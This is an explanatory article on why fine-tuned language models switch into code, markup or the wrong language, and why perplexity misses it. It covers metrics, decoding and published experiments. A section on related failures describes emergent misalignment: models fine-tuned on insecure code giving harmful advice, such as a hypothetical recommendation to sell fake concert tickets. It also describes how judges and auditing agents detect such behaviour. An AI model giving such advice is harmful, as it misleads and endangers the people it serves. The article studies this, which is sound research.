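# Emission-type collapse in fine-tuned language models: why perplexity can miss it and how fixed prompt sets test for it

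## How language models are fine-tuned, scored and sampled

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the ways a text could continue. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, then often fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, more specialised body of text to suit a particular purpose. A fine-tuned model can begin in ordinary prose and then break into program code, HTML or another script, though nothing in the prompt called for it. When fine-tuning makes such breaks markedly more common, the failure is called emission-type collapse. The breaks are obvious to anyone who reads the output, but they may not show up in perplexity, the usual score for a language model, because perplexity is an average over text that people wrote rather than text that the model writes.

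### Tokens and next-token probabilities

Before a model can process a text, a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens. It usually keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones into pieces. The most common method starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into one unit, until the list of units (the vocabulary) reaches a chosen size. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

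Given the tokens so far, the model computes a number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the logits 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". Softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero, so a Python keyword has some probability after any French sentence, though usually a minute one.

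To generate text, the program picks one token from this distribution, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text.

### Fine-tuning

Jurafsky and Martin describe the simplest kind of fine-tuning as continuing to train a finished model on new data, such as legal or medical text. Instruction tuning works the same way on questions and commands paired with suitable responses. Each training step adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the tokens that came next in the examples. Because the probabilities must add up to one, the combined probability of all other tokens falls by the same amount. None of this requires anyone to read text that the model generates.

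*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains two small matrices whose product is added to them. This can cut the number of trainable weights in the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 by a factor of 10,000. In experiments, Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but falls behind when the data exceed what the small matrices can hold.

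### Cross-entropy and perplexity

Training needs a measure of error, and the standard one is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, a probability of 0.01 costs 4.61, and certainty costs nothing. The average cost per token is the cross-entropy. Perplexity is the exponential of that average:

PPL = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(token | preceding text) )

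Here N is the number of tokens, and the sum runs over all of them. Lower perplexity is better. Developers normally compute it on held-out data, which is text they kept out of training, because a model can lower its perplexity on the training text by memorising it.

Take the sentence "The soup is cold", and suppose that each word is one token. The probabilities are invented.

| Token | Probability given the preceding text | Cost (−log p) |
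|---|---|---|
| The | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| soup | 0.05 | 2.996 |
| is | 0.625 | 0.470 |
| cold | 0.5 | 0.693 |

The costs add up to 5.545. Divided by four, that is 1.386, and exp(1.386) is 4. The perplexity of the sentence is 4.

A model that gave each of the four tokens a probability of 0.25 would also score exactly 4. People therefore sometimes describe perplexity as the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among, though Sebastian Raschka warns against taking this literally, because real distributions differ widely from one position to the next. In the table, "soup" was hard to predict and "is" was easy, but the final figure doesn't show this difference. Perplexity is 1 for a perfect predictor and 50,257 for a model that spreads its probability evenly over GPT-2's vocabulary.

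### Teacher forcing and free-running generation

Every probability in the table depends on the true preceding text. When the program scores "is", it supplies "The soup" as context, even if the model would have put a different word after "The". Using the true text as context in this way is called teacher forcing, and both training and perplexity scoring work this way. In free-running generation, the model writes the text itself, and each token it produces becomes part of the context for the next.

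Suppose both procedures start from "The".

| Step | Context under teacher forcing | True next token | Context in free-running generation | Token drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | soup | The | soup |
| 2 | The soup | is | The soup | _ |
| 3 | The soup is | cold | The soup_ | temp |
| 4 | (sentence ends) | | The soup_temp | = |

At step 2 the model draws an underscore, which is unlikely but possible. The text now looks like a variable name, and a model trained on a lot of code will give high probability to more code. The underscore slightly affects the score, because any probability it has can't go to "is". But teacher forcing never reaches "The soup_", so the score doesn't measure what the model would write next.

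Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, described how an early mistake can grow in an earlier type of network. The mistake goes back in as input, and the model may then be in a situation that never arose in training. They replaced some of the true tokens with the model's own during training, and did so more often as training went on. In a test on photo captions, this raised BLEU-4, a measure of overlap with captions written by people, from 28.8 with ordinary training to 30.6. Feeding the model only its own tokens from the start lowered the score to 11.2. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, improved the likelihood of the true captions but lowered BLEU-4 slightly, to 28.1.

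Researchers call the mismatch exposure bias, and they disagree about how much harm it does. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) measured it in a model trained to imitate another on images and text. For 1,000 examples set aside from training, each with an answer longer than 100 tokens, the researchers added up the divergence between the two models' probabilities, once after the true text and once after the imitating model's own text. The difference between the two totals grew as the answers got longer. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) is pessimistic about fine-tuned text models, citing results in which the upper bound on the error grows faster than the length of the text. That bound limits the worst case, so the typical error may be smaller. *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens* (2025) found a considerable loss of quality in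 audio but cited experiments suggesting that exposure bias does little harm to text models.

That seems plausible for the typical case, since a text model can often continue in good English after producing an odd word. It is less reassuring about the occasional continuation that ends up in code, where the odd token changes what kind of text is likely to follow.

### Decoding: how a program picks each token

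A model's output depends on both its probabilities and the decoding rule, which picks a token from the distribution.

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it gives the same text every time for the same prompt. Jurafsky and Martin note that this text tends to be generic and repetitive. Sampling instead draws each token at random according to the probabilities. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) generated 5,000 passages with the large version of GPT-2 under various decoding rules. Beam search, a relative of greedy decoding that looks for a highly probable passage as a whole, produced repetitive loops, while unrestricted sampling produced incoherent text. Holtzman and colleagues attributed the incoherence to the "unreliable tail", tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together come up far too often.

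Sampling at a low temperature is one way to reduce the probability of unlikely tokens. The program divides every logit by the temperature, τ, before it applies softmax. In the toy example from Jurafsky and Martin, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59 and lowers "that" from 0.08 to 0.02. At 0.1, "all" has a probability of 0.95, and sampling is close to greedy decoding. At 10, the four words have nearly equal probabilities, between 0.23 and 0.27.

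Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues proposed as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. With *p* = 0.9, "all", "the" and "your" stay because their probabilities add up to 0.92, and "that" is discarded. Dividing by 0.92 gives the three remaining tokens probabilities of 0.48, 0.36 and 0.16.

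How often this failure appears depends on both the model and its decoding settings. Suppose that after some French sentence a fine-tuned model gives a probability of 0.03 to "import", a common first word in a Python program, and a higher probability to some French word. Greedy decoding will never pick "import". Unrestricted sampling will pick it about three times in a hundred. Top-p sampling will exclude it if the probabilities of likelier tokens already add up to *p*. Perplexity is the same in all three cases because it is calculated from the model's probabilities before any temperature or cut-off is applied.

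### Which perplexities can be compared

Perplexity is an average per token, so it depends on how many tokens the tokenizer splits the text into. If another tokenizer split "soup" into two tokens and the model gave the sentence the same probability as before, the total negative log-probability of 5.545 would be averaged over five tokens instead of four, and the perplexity would fall from 4 to about 3 without any improvement in the prediction.

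Tokenizer differences can change how real models rank by perplexity. In *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, Taylor and McCoy tested models from several families on WikiText-2, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles. The tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3 split the text into 288,768 tokens, and that of Mistral's Mixtral split it into 328,704. To adjust for this, they raised each model's perplexity to the power of its token count divided by Llama's. Mixtral 8x7B's perplexity rose from 4.10 to 4.99, or nearly 22%, while that of Google's Gemma 3 27B rose from 4.74 to 4.90, which moved Mixtral from ahead of Gemma to behind it. Another common remedy is to divide the total loss by the number of bytes or characters in the text, since that number does not depend on the tokenizer.

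Perplexities on different texts are not comparable either, because some texts are easier to predict than others. Bengio and colleagues reported a perplexity of about 7 for photo captions and 1.1 for parsing, in which the model wrote out the grammatical structure of a sentence. Captions are harder to predict because a photo can have many good ones, while most sentences have one correct parse. Similarly, a fine-tuned model with a low perplexity on news articles may not have a low one on source code.

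Perplexity depends on how the text is split, even when the model, tokenizer and text are fixed. A model can process only a limited amount of context at once, so evaluators cut long texts into windows. In Hugging Face's guide *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, the large GPT-2 has a perplexity of 19.44 on WikiText-2 with separate windows and 16.44 with overlapping ones, which give most tokens more preceding text.

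These problems usually don't affect comparisons between a fine-tuned model and its original, because the two normally share a tokenizer and the same person can score both on the same text in the same way.

### Why perplexity is popular

Perplexity takes little compute because one pass through the model scores every token in a window, whereas generating text requires a new pass for each token. It also needs no labels, because the text itself supplies the correct next token. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) attribute perplexity's popularity partly to how easy it is to compute when no other measure is available, but they object that it mixes a model's confidence with its correctness.

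Perplexity is also sensitive to very small changes. If fine-tuning raises the probability of every correct token from 0.50 to 0.51, perplexity falls from 2.00 to 1.96, while the greedy output may not change at all. Thinking Machines used log loss (cross-entropy) rather than tests on generated text in their supervised LoRA experiments because it gives clean results. They found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on this measure, but two models with equal log loss could still write differently.

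### An example of the failure

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on a mixture of documents, then prompts it with the opening of a French article about a town market: "Le marché ouvre à sept heures." (The market opens at seven.) The following continuation is invented.

```
Les premiers clients achètent du pain et des fruits.
Vers midi, les marchands rangent leurs étals.
import pandas as pd
df = pd.read_csv("marche.csv")
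print(df.head())
```

The two French sentences describe early customers buying bread and fruit and traders packing up around noon. They are correct and follow naturally from the opening. The next three lines are valid Python that loads a table of data and prints its first rows, although the prompt contained no request for a program.

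## What counts as emission-type collapse

The fault in the article about the French market is the change between French and Python, though neither is bad writing of its kind. Counting such faults requires first deciding what a kind of text is and when a change from one kind to another is an error.

### Types, off-type completions and collapse

An emission type is the broad kind of text a model produces, such as English prose, French prose, program code, HTML markup or Chinese script. It doesn't depend on topic or quality, so a dull or false answer in French still counts as French prose.

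An off-type completion contains an emission type that the prompt gave no reason for. A prompt can give a reason explicitly, by requesting a script, or through context, as when it is the first half of a web page's source code.

Emission-type collapse is a marked rise in off-type completions after fine-tuning, where those completions drift towards one or a few types. It is a property of a model, so a single off-type completion, such as the French article, cannot establish it. Showing a collapse would require running many prompts on both the fine-tuned model and the original.

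The phrase "emission-type collapse" is rare in published research, but several established terms overlap with it. Translation researchers call output in the wrong language "off-target translation". Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, introduced "language confusion" for the same fault in general-purpose models. The closest match is "code mode collapse", from a blog post, *Replication of Betley et al. (2025)*, about a model that answered ordinary questions with programs. None of these terms covers code, markup and human languages together.

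### Rates and concentration

Suppose a tester runs the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompts with the same sampling settings. For each prompt domain, the off-type rate is the share of completions that are off-type. The rise is the fine-tuned model's rate minus the original model's. Concentration is the share of the fine-tuned model's off-type completions that belong to the most common wrong type. The figures below are invented.

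| Prompt domain | Original model, off-type | Fine-tuned model, off-type | Most common wrong type after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| French news | 2 of 200 (1%) | 36 of 200 (18%) | Code, 30 of 36 (83%) |
| English recipes | 1 of 200 (0.5%) | 20 of 200 (10%) | Code, 17 of 20 (85%) |
| Spanish letters | 24 of 200 (12%) | 26 of 200 (13%) | English prose, 25 of 26 (96%) |
| English contracts | 2 of 200 (1%) | 30 of 200 (15%) | Code, 7 of 30 (23%) |

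The news and recipe prompts show a collapse towards code. On Spanish letters the wrong type is nearly always English, but the original model had almost the same problem, so fine-tuning did not cause it. On contracts fine-tuning also damaged the model, and the rate of wrong-type outputs rose sharply, but this is not a collapse in this sense because those outputs were scattered over many types. Pooling all four domains would hide these differences behind a single rise from 3.6% to 14%. How large a rise counts as "marked" is a judgement the tester should make before seeing any results.

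Rate and concentration are better reported as two separate figures, because a single number that combines them can make a collapse into one type look milder than scattered errors at the same rate. *Large Language Models are Easily Confused* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes such a number for languages, called language confusion entropy. If *p* is a language's share of the output, each expected language adds −(1 − *p*) log *p* to the score and each unexpected one adds −*p* log *p*. When 70% of an output is in the expected language, the score is 0.47 if the other 30% is all in one wrong language and 0.80 if it is split evenly among three. That ordering suits a measure of uncertainty, but it would understate a collapse into one type.

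### Where the switch begins

Some completions have the wrong type from the first token, and others change partway through. Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *OLA*, found both patterns with prompts that mix Korean and English. When the prompt was an English sentence with Korean nouns, most errors were answers that began in the wrong language, and the models almost never switched to the right one. When the prompt was a Korean sentence with English nouns, the models nearly always began correctly, but whole sentences in a third language appeared in about 5% of cases. One Korean answer about verb tenses switched to Chinese in the middle of a word after several numbered points.

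A switch to the wrong language can depend heavily on one token. Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, looked for the first wrong-language token in each faulty response from Llama 3 8B and replaced it with the token that a multilingual version of the model produced at that point. The share of responses with every line in the right language rose from 36.5% to 68.9%, averaged over 15 languages, so one substitution fixed about half of the failures. The multilingual version itself scored 96.8%.

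Sampling explains some of these switches. Marchisio and colleagues examined 15 Chinese responses from Cohere's Command R model and found nine switches into English among 1,500 sampled tokens. Top-p sampling kept 3.56 candidate tokens on average at those nine points, compared with 1.61 elsewhere, so the model was less certain than usual. But in *Language Confusion Gate*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that in 57% of cases in Qwen3-8B, the wrong-language token was the most probable one, so greedy decoding would have picked it too.

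The position of the first off-type token and the length of the completions are both worth recording. Marchisio and colleagues generated at most 100 tokens per prompt, so a switch at token 150 could not have affected their scores.

### Why a working program can be a failed answer

*Replication of Betley et al. (2025)* fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 6,000 examples of insecure code and then asked it questions unrelated to programming. When asked "How do I make a quick buck?", the model produced a web application in Flask, a Python framework.

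A program that serves web pages contains no advice for someone who asked about earning money, even if it is fluent, grammatical and able to run. A poor answer in prose might contain a usable idea or a mistake the reader could correct, but here the reader would have to discard everything and ask again.

A completion can be fluent, in that it follows the conventions of its own type of text, without answering the question. To detect this failure, someone has to read the completion alongside the prompt. A Python parser would accept the program, and a search for repeated phrases would find nothing unusual, because both check only the completion.

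### Hard cases

| Prompt | Completion | Off-type? |
|---|---|---|
| A request in Chinese for a sorting function | Python with Chinese comments | No |
| An English question about the meaning of "c'est la vie" | English prose that quotes the phrase | No |
| A Hebrew question about neural networks | Hebrew prose containing the term "ReLU" | No |
| An English question about baking bread | Correct English prose inside HTML tags | Yes, but the answer is intact |
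| A Spanish question about the weather | A correct reply in English | Yes, from the first token |
| A Korean question about history | Korean prose with one Cyrillic letter | No, but log it separately |

The first three completions mix types for good reason, and Zhang and colleagues list similar cases as legitimate mixing. Fiction is harder to judge because a character may change language for effect. In *CSWBench*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) judge each switch in a story by whether there is a reason for it, whether it suits the context and whether it adds anything. Only the first criterion bears on the off-type label, since a clumsy switch can still have a reason.

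A single word is too short to count as an emission type. The minimum is a full clause of prose, a complete statement of code or a complete HTML element. This minimum settles most disputes over mixed-in words, which are hard to classify. *Are Language Models Borrowing-Blind?* (2025) discusses the English word "really" in a Northern Kurdish sentence. It is not a loanword, because Kurdish has not absorbed it in sound or form, yet speakers do mix languages this way. Choo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *TLPO*, ran their experiments both ignoring English words and treating every one as an error. They considered ignoring them closer to real use, since abbreviations and technical terms are often English.

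The HTML case is the most debatable. A browser would hide the tags and show a good answer, but a plain text window would show the tags too. The output counts as off-type because the prompt gave no reason for markup. It deserves its own label because a short script could strip the tags and recover the answer, which isn't possible with the Flask program.

An English reply to a Spanish question is usually a plain error, though the expected language can depend on the task. Oh and colleagues found that when a Korean instruction came with an English text, people expected a summary in Korean but an edited draft in English. *Do LLMs Speak the User's Language?* (2026) adapts the language of the reply to the user's proficiency, as judged from earlier conversation. A tester can avoid most of this ambiguity by writing each prompt in one language and leaving out translation and editing tasks.

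Zhang and colleagues counted a response as confused if it had even one character from an unintended script. That rule suits a search for rare errors, but a collapse rate built on it would give a stray letter the same weight as a Flask program. Oh and colleagues collected one Korean answer in which the word for colonialism was partly in Cyrillic letters but still sounded right. Stray characters are still worth logging because they became more common in Korean answers with post-training, the later stages that turn a base model into an assistant. The rate was 0.24% for the base version of the open model OLMo and 10.25% for the fully post-trained version.

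### Language confusion and its metrics

Marchisio and colleagues built a benchmark covering 15 languages, with 2,600 prompts that call for an answer in the prompt's own language and 4,500 English prompts that ask for an answer in another language. Their program splits each response into lines and runs fastText, a language-identification tool, on every line of more than four words. A response passes only if all its lines are in the right language, and the line-level pass rate is the share of responses that pass.

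The word-level pass rate covers only the responses that passed the line test. The program looks for English dictionary words in responses in non-Latin-script languages, and for characters from outside the Latin script in responses in Latin-script languages. If 20 of 100 Arabic responses contain a line in English, and 4 of the remaining 80 contain a stray English word, the line-level pass rate is 80% and the word-level pass rate is 76 out of 80, or 95%.

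The base version of Llama 2 70B had an average line-level pass rate of 98.5% on six languages, including Arabic, Korean and Chinese. The instruction-tuned version had 6.0%, mostly because it answered in English. Since the base model did so much better, this looks like a collapse into English prose as well as language confusion.

The benchmark is much less suited to finding code. Marchisio and colleagues removed prompts that call for code or HTML because language-identification tools work poorly on such text. Their line test would skip all three Python lines in the French article because none has more than four words. Those lines also contain only Latin letters, so the article would probably pass both tests as correct French.

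Later papers reuse the benchmark's terms with different meanings. Choo and colleagues define the word pass rate as the share of all generated words that are in the right language. If 10 of 100 responses contain one stray word each, and every response is 100 words long, their rate is 99.9%, while the 2024 benchmark's rate is 90%. Lee, Woo and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs*, score sentences instead of whole responses, and a sentence passes if at least 90% of its words are in the target language. Because fixed rules can't separate confusion from names and common loanwords, they also report the share of responses that score above 0.9.

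Zhang and colleagues found that some prompts in the 2024 benchmark call for mixed languages and that its language detector makes mistakes, so they did not use it. Instead, they chose sentences for translation whose reference translations contain no Latin letters, so any Latin letter in the output is an error. Using prompts that allow no legitimate exceptions is a good way to avoid disputes over labels.

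For models that write out their reasoning before they answer, *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) scores the reasoning and the final answer separately. If a tester scores only the answers, a French answer that follows English reasoning is on-type, and the tester should state that only answers were scored.

Language confusion and off-type output can occur separately. Zhang and colleagues cite a Korean sentence about police entering a prison yard, with the word "yard" in English. The English word is language confusion, but it is too short to be a second emission type. The Flask program is off-type but not in the wrong human language, because the question and Python's keywords are both in English.

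### Other failures with similar names

People often conflate these failures. In a forum post, *Fine-tuned Model Shows Severe Quality Degradation*, a developer describes a model that sometimes switches to English mid-text, although all the fine-tuning data were Chinese. The developer asks about catastrophic forgetting, language drift and mode collapse together. The post also shows that a model can drift towards a type absent from the fine-tuning data.

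**Mode collapse** is a loss of variety. Hamilton (2024), in *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration*, studied 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models and found that successive versions of GPT-3 were less and less able to write from different perspectives. A model that tells the same scarecrow joke whenever someone asks for a joke has mode collapse, but its output is still on-type because the joke is English prose. If a model instead answers every question with a different program, its output is varied but off-type.

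**Model collapse** comes from training models repeatedly on their own output. Gambetta, Gezici and colleagues (2024), in *Learning by Surprise*, define it as a growing departure from human-written text over successive rounds. Their example is prose that keeps repeating phrases such as "The system is designed to...", which is formulaic but still the right type of output. The Flask program, by contrast, appeared after a single round of fine-tuning. EleutherAI's *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* uses the term differently, for low variety after instruction tuning, which Hamilton would call mode collapse.

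Gambetta and colleagues also measure how concentrated next-token probabilities are on a few tokens. This measure can't replace a count of emission types, because the probabilities can be just as concentrated for the next French word as for the next Python keyword.

**Repetitive degeneration** is the looping text that Holtzman and colleagues found with beam search. "The market opens at seven. The market opens at seven." is degenerate English prose, while a Flask program with no repeated lines is off-type but not degenerate. Both problems can also overlap with model collapse. *No Model Required* (2026) found that models repeated more phrases and used a smaller vocabulary after several rounds of fine-tuning.

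**Catastrophic forgetting** is the loss of an earlier ability during later training. If a model used to name Canberra as Australia's capital and now replies "The capital of Australia is Sydney", it may have forgotten a fact, but it still answers in English prose. A model can also produce the wrong type while keeping the ability to produce the right one. The models that Oh and colleagues tested used the expected language for only 61% to 86% of the simpler prompts, but nearly always did so when the prompt named the language. A similar test for the Flask case would be to tell the model to answer in prose. If it then gives sensible advice, it has kept that ability.

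**Emergent misalignment** is broadly harmful behaviour on unrelated prompts after fine-tuning on narrow, harmful data. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) counts a response as emergent misalignment only if a judge model scores it below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, and it falls outside the subject of the fine-tuning data. If a model fine-tuned on insecure code recommended, in good English, selling fake concert tickets, that answer would probably qualify, but it would be on-type. Costa and Vicente (2026) use "collapse" in another sense in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*. They found that models with emergent misalignment gave more extreme and less consistent questionnaire answers when playing different characters.

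The replication shows that a scorer can easily mistake one failure for the other. Its judge, GPT-4o, gave the fine-tuned model a higher misalignment score than the original model, often because its programs had security holes. More than half of the answers were code. The replication also included a control model fine-tuned on secure code, and removing the code answers eliminated most of the difference between the two fine-tuned models. The three-part rule would have excluded many of these programs from the start, because the fine-tuning data was about code.

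## How fine-tuning makes a model produce the wrong kind of text

The Qwen model in the insecure-code replication almost never answered ordinary questions with programs before fine-tuning, but did so more often afterward. The main explanation is that a language model infers from the prompt what kind of document it is continuing, and fine-tuning raises the prior probability of the training format so much that a short prompt no longer outweighs it.

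### Inferring the kind of document

A document that starts as a recipe usually continues as one, so a model predicts the next token better if it infers the type of document. Xie, Liang and colleagues proposed in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) that models learn to do this during pretraining. They trained small networks on artificial documents, and the networks could then learn a task from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights.

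*In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) puts the idea into a formula. For a finite list of document types, it is:

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | c) p(c | x)

Here x is the prompt, y is the continuation and c is a hidden concept, such as the type of document. The sum runs over all types, and each type counts in proportion to its probability given the prompt. Bayes' rule supplies that probability:

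p(c | x) ∝ p(x | c) p(c)

The prior, p(c), is how likely the type is before the model has seen the prompt. The factor p(x | c) is how likely the prompt would be in a document of that type. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes this second factor as the way a prompt evokes one concept rather than another.

The numbers below are invented. Suppose that prose and code are the only types, and that "How do I make a quick buck?" is 20 times as likely to appear in prose as in code. The posterior odds of code are then the prior odds divided by 20.

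| Model and prompt | Prior odds, code to prose | Evidence for prose in the prompt | Posterior odds, code to prose | Probability of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, question alone | 1 to 50 | 20 to 1 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Fine-tuned, question alone | 20 to 1 | 20 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Fine-tuned, question plus "Answer in plain English" | 20 to 1 | 2,000 to 1 | 1 to 100 | 1% |

The question is equally strong evidence for prose in the first two rows, and only the prior differs, by a factor of 1,000. The third row shows that a clear instruction should restore the right type of text. Oh and colleagues similarly found that models nearly always used the expected language once the prompt named it.

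The model's own output also becomes evidence, because each token joins the context for the next. Suppose the model in the third row draws "import", which is 300 times as likely in code as in prose. The odds of code rise from 1:100 to 3:1, so its probability jumps from 1% to 75%. An article can turn into a program this way after several good sentences. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* also considers a model that acts only on the most probable concept instead of averaging over all of them, which could make the switch even more abrupt.

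This account describes behaviour, and the weights need not contain anything like a list of document types with a prior for each. It also may not cover every case. Nie and colleagues traced switches into the wrong language to failures in a model's final layers, and greatly reduced the switches by editing a small set of neurons. Some errors may therefore arise late, when the model selects words in a particular language, rather than from a wrong inference about the document.

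### How quickly the format takes over

In *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) introduced the term "format specialization" for a model's overfitting to the format of its fine-tuning task, which they took to include language, length, style and punctuation. They fine-tuned mT5, a 13-billion-parameter multilingual model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every answer in the training data was "True" or "False".

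They then gave the model trivia questions, each preceded by one worked example. After 300 training steps, 90% of the outputs were "True" or "False". After 500 steps, so were more than 99% of the outputs for prompts that asked for a translation from English into German. The model still mostly used the trained format, even though a worked example is a much stronger cue than a bare question. The training was fairly heavy, though. With 64 examples per step and 2,490 in the dataset, 300 steps is nearly eight passes through the data.

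A bare "True" is too short to count as an emission type. In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the same model to translate English into French, and the results come closer to a change of emission type. In their sample outputs, the model wrote French when the prompt asked for German and when the task was to summarise a text in English. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

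The researchers tested whether the model learned the format before the content by making a second version of the true-or-false data with the answers shuffled, so that they kept the right format but had no relation to the sentences. At the start of training, the two datasets pushed the model's weights in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity near 1. After 400 steps, the similarity was about 0.2. Early training therefore mostly taught the model to output one of two words.

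Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*, found a similar pattern in ordinary prose. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL and two sizes of LLaMA 2 on up to a million biomedical abstracts. They also had ChatGPT rewrite 1,000 abstracts, changing only the topic, the style or the facts each time. For example, one version of an abstract about a rare tumour changed the topic to financial fraud, and another changed the style to casual English. If fine-tuning raises the probability of the original abstracts relative to the casual versions, the model has shifted towards academic style.

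Topic and style accounted for most of the improvement on biomedical abstracts and most of the deterioration on general web text, while facts accounted for only a small part of either change. The shift in topic and style was strongest in about the first ten tokens, where the models learned it from 1,000 to 10,000 documents. LoRA with less than 0.1% of the weights trainable produced the shift about as well as full fine-tuning, whereas learning facts took far more capacity. A higher learning rate strengthened the shift without teaching the models more facts.

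A bias in the opening tokens would favour completions that are the wrong type from the start. Zhang and Wu also found a weaker bias at position 100 and beyond. Because it acts at every step, it could cause a switch at many points in a long completion. But they measured the probabilities of existing English text, not what the models wrote, and a change from academic to casual English is much smaller than one from prose to code. They also found that rap lyrics, which are further from the training style, lost more probability than casual prose.

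### Traces on unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) later looked for the same bias inside the model. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, they studied 33 models fine-tuned on narrow material, such as risky financial advice or false facts about baking. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text and recorded the activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes each token. For each of the first five token positions, they averaged the difference in activations between the two models across all the texts.

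When the researchers translated this average into words, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens related to the fine-tuning subject. The average should contain little about that subject if fine-tuning affected only relevant prompts. Adding an enlarged copy of the difference to a model's activations made it write text much like its fine-tuning data. A model fine-tuned on false baking facts, asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, produced a heading about a cake-baking method. An AI agent given these results identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that could only chat with the models, for up to 50 exchanges.

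Minder and colleagues suspected overfitting, because a model can lower its loss by always representing the subject that all its training examples share. They tested this on three models by replacing the activations along the direction of the difference with those of the original model. All three models then predicted the fine-tuning data worse, and two predicted general text better. The third model's result on general text was hard to interpret because fine-tuning had changed its activations so much overall.

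A constant shift across all prompts is close to what a raised prior would look like inside the model. It is not yet a collapse, because the model produced the baking text only after the researchers had amplified the difference. Breadth of data also matters, since fine-tuning on varied conversations left little or no detectable trace.

### Cues that point to the wrong type

Fine-tuning on a broad mixture of datasets can still go wrong, because it may leave the prior on code reasonable but teach the model to treat an irrelevant feature of the prompt as a sign that it should write code. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, found this in Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published all of its training data. The model sometimes wrote unrequested programs when a prompt used formal vocabulary. The word "elucidate", for example, appears about 2,000 times in the training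 data, and 85% of those uses come from a single coding dataset.

GPT-5.1 made a similar error. Given a list of suggestions such as going for a walk if it's sunny and staying in with a book if it's raining, it rewrote the list as a Python program. Murray and colleagues attribute this to the repeated "if", but they couldn't check because OpenAI's training data is not public.

They found these cases with a program that repeatedly rewrites prompts to provoke a chosen fault. For Tülu 3, 47% of the final prompts and answers showed needless code. Because the program searches for failures, this figure can't be treated as the rate in ordinary use. The link to "elucidate" is a correlation, since the researchers ran their retraining experiments on a different fault, the rejection of true statements.

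In terms of Bayes' rule, the error here is in the likelihood p(x | c), not the prior p(c). A raised prior should affect nearly all weakly worded prompts, while a false cue affects only the prompts that contain it.

### Chinese answers to English prompts

Few experiments vary the training mixture and count outputs of the wrong type. Li, Ying and colleagues (2025) did so in *COIG-Writer*, a study of creative writing. Their dataset has 1,665 Chinese examples, each with a prompt, an account of the reasoning behind the piece and the finished text. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose assistant, on these examples alone and on mixtures with general data, then gave each model 353 writing prompts in English.

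The reported figures of 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 added general examples are per language. Each mixture had equal numbers in Chinese and English, so the totals were 2,000, 10,000 and 20,000.

| Writing examples | General examples, both languages | Writing data as share of total | English prompts that drew Chinese text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,665 | 0 | 100% | 12.18% (43) |
| 1,665 | 2,000 | 45% | 1.70% (6) |
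| 1,665 | 10,000 | 14% | 1.42% (5) |
| 1,665 | 20,000 | 8% | 1.13% (4) |
| 0 | 20,000 | 0% | 1.42% (5) |

The rate falls at every step as the general data increases, but almost the whole fall comes with the first 2,000 examples. Each later step is a difference of one prompt, which could easily be chance, so the results don't establish a smooth dose-response. The model with no writing data produced Chinese text for five prompts, so the mixtures had already reached the background rate.

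After the first step, nearly three quarters of the examples (2,665 of 3,665) were stillChinese, yet the problem almost disappeared. A simple preference for the majority language would not explain this. A likelier reason is that the mixture now included English prompts with English answers, so the language of the prompt again helped predict the language of the answer. If so, the general data both strengthened this cue and lowered the prior on Chinese.

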